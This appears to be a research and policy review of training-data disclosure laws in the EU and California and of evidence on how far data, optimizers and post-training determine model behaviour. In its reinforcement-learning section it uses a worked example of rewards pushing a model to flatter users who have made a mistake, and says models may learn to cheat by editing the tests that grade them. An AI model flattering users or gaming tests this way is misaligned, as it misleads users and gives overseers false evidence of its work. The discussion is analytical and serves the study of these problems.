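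In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission tells copyright holders, who stood to gain the most from the summaries, to expect a list of the top 10 percent of scraped domains. OpenAI's and Google's summaries list only categories of site, so a newspaper can't look up its own website in them. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular site that isn't on the list.

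The summaries are more informative about personal data. OpenAI discloses that it may train on conversations from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool, unless users opt out. Maynard considers the answers on user data among the few that contain information a marketing page would not. On competition, a developer must name any model on the market that generated its synthetic data, although OpenAI also mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" without naming them.

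The summaries are of little use to a company assessing the diversity of training data. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's data as having "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". A company planning a service in Maltese could infer that the model was trained on some Maltese, but it would have to test the model to find out whether the amount was enough. Developers need to describe regional or demographic characteristics only where the information is "readily available", so a developer that never measured them can leave them out.

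Of its aims, the template does worst at helping researchers evaluate risks. It has no field for the amount of text on hazardous subjects or for the removal of legal but dangerous material. A researcher can learn that a model's training data included scientific papers, but that is true of almost every large model. The template would need to include proportions by subject to be much more useful for evaluating risks.

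### Enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and some of the developers it contacted had not published a summary. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request, and then a fine if it ignores that too.

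The prospect of enforcement may have made developers more punctual. A summary is due by the day a model goes on the EU market. Google dated the first version of its Gemini 3 Pro summary at least seven months after the model's release, and OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary three months after that model's release. But OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, one day before the release.

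Enforcement could also make the summaries more complete, for instance if the AI Office insisted on the domain lists, but it is less likely to make them more reliable. The Commission's notice rules out a "work-by-work assessment" of whether particular content was in the training data, so an outsider who doubts an answer would have to test it against the model.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

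California's AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI systems available to Californians. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets across twelve categories. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that these include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material. The law does not require a list of individual works. OpenAI's response, as Orr describes it, mentions public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labeled data and user data, which are roughly the same categories as in the EU template.

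In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Model Republic criticizes the law for requiring developers to give the date they began using a dataset but not to disclose whether it contains benchmark questions or information about biological weapons. Both disclosures would improve forecasts of a model's behavior, because they bear on how far to trust its test scores and on what it could help someone do.

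xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block the law. In its complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, the company called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that the law takes its property without compensation and compels it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution.

In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him faulting xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which fell short of the likelihood he required. xAI appealed. Popular AI's *Can California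 force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that on 18 November xAI asked the appeals court to reverse the ruling, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

### Trade secrets and the case for compulsion

xAI's argument is partly economic. Developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, the company told the court, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), and the data loses value once rivals know about it. This is most convincing for proportions, since a competitor that copied them could skip trial runs like the Olmo team's.

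The trade secret argument is much weaker for broad categories, because a rival gains nothing from learning that a language model's data includes web pages and code. To show that the law took its property, xAI had to establish that the information it must disclose is a trade secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found its claim too abstract. xAI has also published an EU summary for its Grok 4.5 model, so it can evidently tolerate some disclosure, at least when the alternative is a large fine. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, accepts that developers can't share all training data openly but argues that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information that others have legitimate reasons to want.

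Disclosing the proportions of training data still creates a conflict, because the figures most useful for forecasting a model's behavior are also the most valuable to a rival. As a compromise, a developer could publish only the amount of data on each topic. It could also give the full mixture to a regulator in confidence, but outside researchers would then have to rely on the regulator's forecasts.

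The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of the free-speech organization's brief to the appeals court, argues that large companies control the information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can loosen that control and help people make informed decisions. The record of voluntary disclosure supports the case for such laws. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the think tank Open Future, found only very brief descriptions of the data behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two models released after the EU duty took effect but before anyone could enforce it.

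The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, also mostly reflects what companies disclosed before they had filed EU summaries. Orr notes that the opacity it found about training data particularly concerns how developers acquire the data and what its characteristics are. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the index, quotes Anthropic on its kinds of sources, such as paid contractors and users who opted in, and at some length on how politely its crawler behaves, but these quotes reveal little about the data's content.

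The number of EU summaries rose from five to 80 in under a year, and several of them name datasets that readers can download and inspect. The usual objection to mandatory disclosure is that it produces only paperwork. Orr borrows the phrase "transparency theater" for disclosures that comply with a law without informing anyone, and the summaries from OpenAI and Google support his criticism. These vague summaries seem to be a reason to enforce the template more strictly, and perhaps to revise it, rather than to abandon it.

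Orr doubts that even much finer detail would be enough. He argues that knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why it is there, and that developers tend to describe a messy series of decisions afterwards as if it had been orderly. For example, outsiders don't know how companies' crawlers choose which pages to collect. Orr is concerned with accountability, and people who want to contest a decision do need to know the reasons for it.

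The objection is weaker for prediction, because the same text in the same training run affects a model the same way whatever the developer's reasons for choosing it. Those reasons are useful to a forecaster mainly when facts about the data's composition are missing. Orr cites research suggesting that crawlers' choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions. If a developer explained how its crawler chose pages, a reader could estimate the strength of that slant, but a table of the collected text by date, language and type of site would show it more directly.

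## How much the data decides, compared with optimizer settings

The summaries that developers publish in the EU and California describe a model's data but not its optimizer settings, which govern how training updates the weights. These settings include the update rule, the learning rate (roughly, the size of each update) and the batch size. If two developers could train on the same text and get very different models by changing these settings, even a perfect description of the text would be a poor guide to a model's behavior. The data seems to affect a pretrained model's loss far more than the settings do. The settings matter more for how well a model holds up under further training, and reinforcement learning can change dispositions in ways that a list of texts would not show.

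### Loss-to-loss scaling

A developer can measure a model's loss on any text, including text it never trained on. Loss-to-loss scaling is the relation between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, describe it with a shifted power law:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_y$ are a model's losses on datasets $x$ and $y$. The floor $E_x$ is the lowest loss on $x$ that any amount of training on the model's corpus could reach, and $E_y$ is the same for $y$, so both depend on the corpus. The constants $K$ and $\kappa$ come from fitting the curve to a few hundred checkpoints.

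Suppose, with invented numbers, that $x$ is ordinary web text, $y$ is a set of exam questions, and a corpus has $E_x=2.0$, $E_y=2.5$, $K=1.5$ and $\kappa=1.5$. A model that reaches a loss of 3.0 on web text should have an exam loss of $1.5 \times 1.0^{1.5} + 2.5 = 4.0$. If more training lowers its web loss to 2.64, its exam loss should fall to $1.5 \times 0.64^{1.5} + 2.5 \approx 3.27$. A second corpus, with fewer textbooks, might have the same constants except for $E_y=3.1$. A model trained on that corpus to a web loss of 3.0 would have an exam loss of 4.6, and would need a web loss of about 2.71 to match the first model's 4.0.

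To find out what changes the curve, Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama models, which are transformers like most language models, and Mamba models, which have a very different design, in sizes from 59 million to 420 million weights. They also used public models of up to 20 billion weights. For each factor, they compared models that matched in other respects and measured the area between the fitted curves over a range of 2 bits per byte. Bits per byte is a unit of loss that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

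| Factor | What they varied | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Two filtered web corpora and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Mainly Llama and Mamba | 0.02 |
| Model size | Number and width of layers | 0.02 |
| Context length (how much text the model reads at once) | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule, and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) | 0.02 |
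| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Several common ones | 0.01 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the data moved the curve by 0.11 bits per byte on average, while changing anything else moved it by about 0.01. They also gave the tokenizer a large role in an early version of the paper, but the published version lists it among the factors with limited impact.

Four of their models, listed below, show the effect. They have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages that none of them trained on. C4 is a filtered web corpus, and HellaSwag is a test of predicting how everyday scenes continue. The test losses measure how well a model predicts the correct answer.

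| Model | Training corpus | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on MMLU | Loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

The models trained on the Pile, which is rich in scientific papers, do better on exam questions, while those trained on C4, which consists of web pages, do better on everyday scenes. A reader might well have guessed this from the names of the corpora alone. Architecture also makes some difference, as the two C4 models are 0.29 apart on MMLU, but the gap between corpora is larger.

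### Other update rules

The figure for optimizer settings comes from a narrow test. Every model the researchers trained for the comparison used the update rule AdamW, a variant of Adam. They also tried Adam itself, but dropped those runs because they generally failed. Developers have since begun to use quite different rules, notably Muon, which spreads each update more evenly over the directions in which a layer's weights can move.

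Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, compared six update rules, including Adam and Muon, on models of 124 million to 4.5 billion weights. They asked whether two models find the same tokens hard. For models with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and any two tokens $d$ and $d'$, the exact condition is

$$L(\theta,d)-L(\theta,d') = L(\theta',d)-L(\theta',d')$$

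which holds only if one model's loss is lower than the other's by the same amount on every token. With the same training data, all six rules came close to this after about 2,000 steps, measured on batches of text. Muon's losses on 20,480 batches were roughly Adam's minus 0.07, whether the batch was easy or hard. When Zhang and colleagues trained one of the models on scientific papers or code instead of web text, the pattern broke down, even with the same update rule.

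This is good evidence that the data determines which text is easy for a model, while the optimizer affects how well the model does overall. But the agreement between update rules was weaker on text unlike the training data, and it did not hold between a normal model and a very narrow one. The result is therefore less reassuring for a forecaster who cares most about unusual text, such as a rare language or a laboratory protocol.

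### Where on the curve a model ends up

The curve gives the test loss for a given training loss. Compute and the optimizer partly determine the training loss a developer reaches, and developers rarely publish it. An outsider also needs the curve's constants, and the only way to get them is to train models on the corpus and test them. These models can be small because model size barely changes the curve, which also helps explain why developers can choose data mixtures from small trial runs. But a coarse disclosure doesn't give an outsider enough information to train even small models on the corpus.

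How much the optimizer affects the training loss is less settled. In a common approximation, loss falls with the number of weights $N$ as $L \propto N^{-\alpha}$, and forecasters usually treat $\alpha$ as a constant set by the data and architecture. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found an $\alpha$ of about 0.31 with one update rule and 0.12 with plain gradient descent. If this held for language models, doubling model size would cut the loss by about 19 percent with the first rule and 8 percent with the second, and the first rule's advantage would grow with every doubling.

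However, Ramani and Jain used random-feature regression, a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer, and they leave open whether the result carries over to language models. Nobody trains large language models with plain gradient descent, so the more relevant comparison is between their stand-ins for AdamW and Muon, whose exponents of 0.16 and 0.31 are still far apart.

Other work suggests that the choice of optimizer matters less. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) tested seven optimizers on a one-layer model of a language model's output. The optimizers followed different paths during training, but once tuned, their losses all fell with the amount of data $D$ as roughly $D^{-1/3}$, and the choice of optimizer changed only the constant multiplying this term.

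Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, worked with real language models, of 50 million to 1.5 billion weights, and five optimizers. When they fitted each optimizer separately, the exponent for data came out at 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon. These numbers mean little, because the fitted constants can trade off against each other and leave the curve almost unchanged. Volkova and colleagues got more stable fits by giving all the optimizers the same exponents:

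$$L = \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}} + E$$

Only $\rho_N$ and $\rho_D$ differ between optimizers, and both equal 1 for AdamW. An optimizer with $\rho_D = 1.3$ does as well as AdamW would with 30 percent more data. In this framework, a better optimizer is much like extra compute, and a forecaster who already knows the model's benchmark scores has probably accounted for most of the optimizer's effect.

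Even if Ramani and Jain are right about large models, that would not contradict the loss-to-loss result, because a model whose training loss falls faster could still move along the same curve.

These results are all about loss, which is weak evidence about safety. Mamba models never beat chance on two of the multiple-choice tests, yet the power law fitted their losses on those tests just as well, so an accurate forecast of loss may not show whether a model can answer the questions. Loss is also an average over tokens. If two models' losses differ by 5 on one token in 100,000 and match on the rest, their average losses differ by only 0.00005, even if that token determines whether a model helps with a weapon.

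### Seven years of corpora and recipes

A 2026 experiment compared data with nearly everything else in pretraining at once. The researchers took one public corpus and one published model recipe (covering the architecture, optimizer and learning rate schedule) for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with the combinations. They scored the models on ten benchmarks and measured how much less compute a newer corpus or recipe needed to reach the same score.

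At a budget of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, the 2025 corpus was 12.0 times as efficient as the 2019 corpus, while the 2025 recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe. The researchers also fitted a simple sum to the scores at about a third of that budget:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{effect of recipe} + \text{effect of corpus}$$

Adding separate effects for the corpus and the optimizer settings explained 88 percent of the variance. With only one model trained for each combination of corpus and settings, part of the remaining 12 percent is noise. If the two effects are additive, a forecaster can estimate what a corpus contributes without knowing the optimizer settings, which would be convenient because developers often keep both the corpus and the settings secret.

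The gains are less independent when measured in compute. If the two gains multiplied, the 2025 corpus and recipe together would be about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 pair. The measured gain is only about 15-fold, not much more than the gain from the corpus alone.

The experiment also used very little compute, enough to train a model of roughly 300 million weights on 6 billion tokens. Pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model took about 100,000 times as much. Many recipe improvements are meant to keep very large training runs stable, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit. Small models may also benefit more from carefully chosen text, since they have less room to store junk. The benchmarks were fairly easy and mostly multiple choice, which probably explains why the Pile, with its patents and medical papers, did worse than a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked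 to. And because each recipe bundles the architecture with the optimizer, the 3.7 includes the effects of both.

Most of the corpora behind the 12-fold gain were selections from Common Crawl, so much of the improvement came from better extraction and filtering. A summary that names only Common Crawl does not show this processing, which makes the gain less encouraging for readers of disclosures than it looks.

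### Models with equal loss that behave differently

Two models can have the same loss and respond differently to further training. Fine-tuning a model on new material usually makes it somewhat worse at what it knew before, an effect called forgetting. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain the difference with an approximation. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on the original data rises by about

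$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,h$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. A model in a wide, flat valley has a small $h$ and loses little when its weights move. One in a narrow valley can have the same loss at the bottom and lose much more.

Watts and colleagues compared AdamW with sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flat regions of the loss by training the model to do well even after a small harmful change to its weights. They pretrained 60-million-weight models on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, loss on the original kind of text rose by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with sharpness-aware minimization. The sharpness-aware models also forgot less when the researchers compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, and this is the comparison that counts against the view that the data decides the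 outcome. In a separate test on a one-billion-weight model, a short sharpness-aware stage late in training reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on math.

An ordinary optimizer setting, such as the learning rate, can also affect a model's behavior. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained models with 6 million weights at different learning rates until all of them reached a loss of 3.2 on English. They then fine-tuned the models to equal loss on Spanish. Those pretrained with a higher learning rate forgot less English. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

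The choice of optimizer can also change how well a model performs on new text. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same web corpus.

| Loss after pretraining | AdamW | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text like the training corpus | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
| Instructions and answers | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Math problems | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |
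| Programming exercises | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |

If both models were on the same loss-to-loss curves, a gain of 0.036 on web text would have to produce gains seven to nine times as large elsewhere. That slope seems steep, so Muon may well have moved the model to a different curve. The table doesn't show how much results vary across random seeds, and GPT-2 small is very small by current standards. Still, the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that update rules agree less on text far from the training data.

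Liu, Wang and Zhang also found that a model forgets least when the developer fine-tunes it with the same optimizer as in pretraining. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that forgetting depends strongly on both the optimizer and the data used in fine-tuning. Code and math data usually cause the most forgetting, and music the least. A list of fine-tuning datasets would therefore give a reader some idea of the forgetting, but not enough to estimate how much occurred.

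Some evidence suggests that the optimizer also affects robustness. Gradient descent tends to learn simple patterns first, while *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) argues that Muon learns all the patterns at once. This can make a model less robust when the data contains spurious clues, which are patterns that predict the right answer in training but not in use. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that an optimizer affects what kind of solution a network finds as well as how fast it gets there.

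These findings are consistent with the loss-to-loss result, which is about average losses straight after pretraining. But people mostly use models that have gone through several more stages of training. Marek and colleagues note that forgetting can affect safety and alignment behavior as well as skills. Two models with the same data and the same loss might therefore keep their safety training to different degrees after a customer fine-tunes them, and a data summary would not reveal this difference.

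### What post-training changes

Post-training often begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether a model's cognitive biases come mainly from this stage or from pretraining. These biases are systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. To measure one of them, anchoring, the researchers asked the model how much of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The bias score measures how far the extra question shifts the answer.

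Researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made twelve models, and scored them on 32 biases. They then grouped the models by pretrained model or by instruction set and compared how tight the groups were using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction set scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than MMLU scores did, but averaging over seeds showed a fairly stable pattern.

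So pretraining had the larger influence, although 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlap a good deal. The experiment also can't show that the pretraining data was responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as corpus. Itzhak and colleagues didn't have the means to pretrain models that differed only in their data. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned, but those models also differ in more than their data.

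On a test of whether a model accepts valid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, the pretrained OLMo and T5 models both scored close to zero. After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction sets, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. Pretraining seems to have determined the direction of the bias, which was barely visible until fine-tuning brought it out. This makes forecasting look harder, because someone who tested only the pretrained models would have missed the bias.

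### Why reinforcement learning weakens a forecast

Instruction tuning uses a fixed set of texts, which a developer can list. Reinforcement learning depends on prompts, a scoring rule and often an environment, such as a simulated computer, in which the model works through tasks. A developer could publish every prompt and still leave out the scoring rule, which determines much of what the model learns from this training.

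A standard formula shows how much this can matter. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With such a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal result of training is a model that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability and $r$ is the reward. The earlier training data affects the result through $\pi_0$, and the scoring rule affects it through an exponential.

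Suppose that when a user has made a mistake, the starting model flatters them 5 percent of the time and corrects them otherwise, and that $\lambda$ is 0.2. If the rule gives flattery a reward of 1 and correction a reward of 0, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and the trained model flatters these users 89 percent of the time. If the rewards are reversed, it flatters them about 0.04 percent of the time. The corpus and prompts are the same in both cases, so a reader who had only a complete list of the texts would have to make the same forecast for both models.

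Real training only approximates this ideal, and the starting model still matters. With the same reward for flattery, a habit that began at one answer in a million would rise only to about one in 7,000. Earlier data can therefore give a forecaster some evidence about which behaviors are common enough for rewards to amplify, but much less about which ones the developer will reward, sometimes by accident. If a programming task counts as solved when its tests pass, and the model can edit the tests, training may reinforce cheating. The developer would document the task under "programming exercises" whether or not it had closed that loophole.

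A description of the scoring rules and environments would probably help a forecaster predict a model's dispositions more than a longer list of data sources. It might not be enough, because the grader is often another language model, and the forecaster would then also need to know what that model tends to reward.

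## Predicting knowledge and skills from counts and mixtures

Knowledge should be easier to forecast than dispositions. The simplest forecast is that a model is more likely to know a fact if more documents in its corpus state it. This is true on average, but an outsider can often estimate the counts without any disclosure. Researchers forecast skills mostly from the data mixture, and doing so usually takes more information than developers publish.

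### Counting the documents behind a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares how often models answer quiz questions correctly with how many documents in a corpus mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, the researchers used a program that tags people, places and things to count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000.

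A straight line through these two points, with the count $c$ on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 15 + 10\,\log_{10} c$$

in percentage points. For facts with 300 documents each, the predicted accuracy is $15 + 10 \times 2.48 \approx 40$ percent. Doubling the count to 600 adds only three points. The line predicts that BLOOM knows about two in five of these facts, but not which ones. It also breaks down at the extremes, since a fact with a billion documents would get 105 percent.

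People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also ran an ablation in which they deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, removing about 30 percent of the web corpus C4, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion weights. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly as the original on questions that had few.

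Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy still rises with frequency in a newer model, OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3), at every size up to 32 billion weights. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on Wikipedia after labeling which person, place or thing each phrase refers to. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views or mentions of either one alone.

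Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency with model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, they fitted

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S - 5.19\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights in billions and $S$ is the number of published works on the topic. For a model with 70 billion weights and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum in brackets is $2.73 + 1.84 - 5.19 = -0.62$, which gives a score of 0.35. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

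| Works on the topic | 70 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Model size alone explained 42 percent of the variation in scores, and topic frequency explained another 18 percent. Very large models still score lower on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works.

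### Public counts as a substitute for disclosure

Smith and colleagues took $S$ from OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly works, and had no access to any model's training data. Anyone can therefore make the same forecast for a model whose developer discloses only its size.

Counts from a public corpus can approximate counts from a model's undisclosed training data because large corpora resemble each other. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each quiz question in five public corpora, including the Pile and Wikipedia, and the rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. They also estimated counts for GPT-3, whose training data is secret, by scaling up counts from a public collection of web pages, and found the same trend of accuracy rising with document count.

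A fair baseline for judging a disclosure should therefore include public counts as well as model size and benchmark scores. A developer's own counts would probably add little beyond that baseline when forecasting which common facts an ordinary English-language model knows. They should help more when a corpus is unusual, or when a reader wants to compare two models. Smith and colleagues found that models of the same size could differ in score by up to 0.23, which neither size nor topic frequency can explain. Some of that gap may come from differences in data that a good disclosure would reveal.

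### From common numbers to general rules

Counts also predict some failures of skill. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave multiplication problems to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. After two worked examples, the model's average accuracy was 36 percent. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth in the corpus than when it was among the least common tenth, although even those less common numbers appeared millions of times.

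Frequency may not account for the whole gap. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small and round numbers dominate training text. These numbers are also easier to multiply, though the review still lists skewed number frequencies as a cause of arithmetic errors. The gap was much smaller for addition, at 17 points, and almost disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. Frequency seems to matter less once a model has learned a rule that works for any number.

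In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models at different points in training questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the name they had seen more often, in this case France. Later they favored whichever name came first, or whichever came last, and finally they learned to compare the areas. The phases came in the same order in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion weights, though not every phase appeared for every model and task.

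Chan and colleagues also trained small models on 1.1 billion tokens, varying the share of the text made up of example comparisons. The models learned to compare areas when examples made up 0.1 percent of the text, but never when they made up 0.01 percent or less. Someone who counted only country names could have predicted the early mistakes but not whether the model would eventually stop making them.

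### Forecasting from proportions

Data mixing laws predict a model's loss on one kind of text from the proportions of all the sources in its training data. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares several, including an exponential law from Ye and colleagues:

$$L_i \approx c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\,h_j\Big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on text of kind $i$ and $h_j$ is the share of source $j$ in the mixture. The constants $c_i$, $k_i$ and $t_{ij}$ come from training small models on different mixtures. A negative $t_{ij}$ means that more of source $j$ lowers the loss on text of kind $i$.

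Suppose, with invented numbers, that for math text $c=1.5$ and $k=1.5$, and that $t$ is −4 for math, −1 for code and 0 for everything else. A mixture with 5 percent math and 10 percent code has a predicted math loss of $1.5+1.5e^{-0.3}\approx 2.61$. Raising the code to 30 percent lowers the predicted loss to about 2.41 without any more math. Raising the math to 10 percent instead would have the same effect.

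The formula fits small experiments well. *Aioli* (2024) reports that it explained an average of 99.1 percent of the variance in loss across six datasets, with a mean squared error of 0.00089, so a typical error in the loss was about 0.03. However, these figures are for the mixtures used to fit the formula. A forecaster also needs to know how well it works on new mixtures and larger models.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, tested both, with a method much like the one the Olmo team used to choose its mixture. They trained 512 models with one million weights each on random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile, and predicted the loss $y$ on web pages from the shares $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Their simplest formula is a weighted sum:

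$$y = \omega_0 + \omega_1x_1 + \dots + \omega_nx_n$$

The researchers also tried a method that combines many decision trees and can capture interactions between sources. To choose a mixture for a large model, they averaged the 100 mixtures predicted to perform best.

The test used 64 models with one billion weights, trained on new mixtures. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97 with decision trees and 0.88 with the weighted sum. All 512 small models together used only about 2 percent as much compute as one of the larger ones. But the method predicts only the order of the mixtures, because small models have different losses from large ones.

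It also assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models grow. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes newer laws in which the mixture also affects how fast the loss falls with model size, so the best mixture for a small model may not be best for a large one.

### How often small models pick the right data

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often a small experiment leads to the right choice of data. They compared 25 data recipes, meaning corpora with particular choices of sources, filtering and mixing. For each recipe they trained models of 14 sizes, from four million to one billion weights, with three random seeds, which made 1,050 models in all. (They released the models, so others can score them for further properties, such as social bias.)

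One study compared all 300 pairs of training data recipes to test whether the recipe that did better in a small model also did better at one billion weights, averaged over ten benchmarks. Results from models with 150 million weights predicted the better recipe about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the same compute, eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes were no more accurate than ranking the recipes at a single size.

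The average hides large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | How well small models predicted the better recipe |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | Well, even with 100,000 times less compute than the large models |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | Well, with little compute |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | Well, but only with much more compute |
| HumanEval and MBPP (programming) | Barely better than chance from test scores, but about 80% from the probability given to the right answer |
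| SocialIQA (social situations) | Poorly at every size |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | No better than chance until the researchers used unfinished versions of the large models themselves |
| Two math benchmarks | Barely better than chance by either measure |

A benchmark is predictable when the differences between recipes are large compared with the differences between random seeds. On some benchmarks, the data hardly affects the score. In the RegMix experiments, the worst and best of the 64 mixtures were 1.5 points apart on SocialIQA, but 14.6 points apart on LAMBADA, a test of finishing passages. It's also hard to rank recipes for math using models that can barely do math.

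These results are encouraging for developers and anyone studying an open-data model, but not for readers of a public summary. A model with one billion weights is also small by current standards, so the 80 percent figure may not hold for a frontier model.

### Facts under several names

A count of mentions is only as accurate as the search that produced it. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that documents may also call "Buffalo", "The Bills" or "the team". Searching a corpus for the exact name misses many of these mentions, but adding nicknames also returns passages about the city and the animal. In one test, only 27 percent of the passages found by a search with nicknames were about the intended subject.

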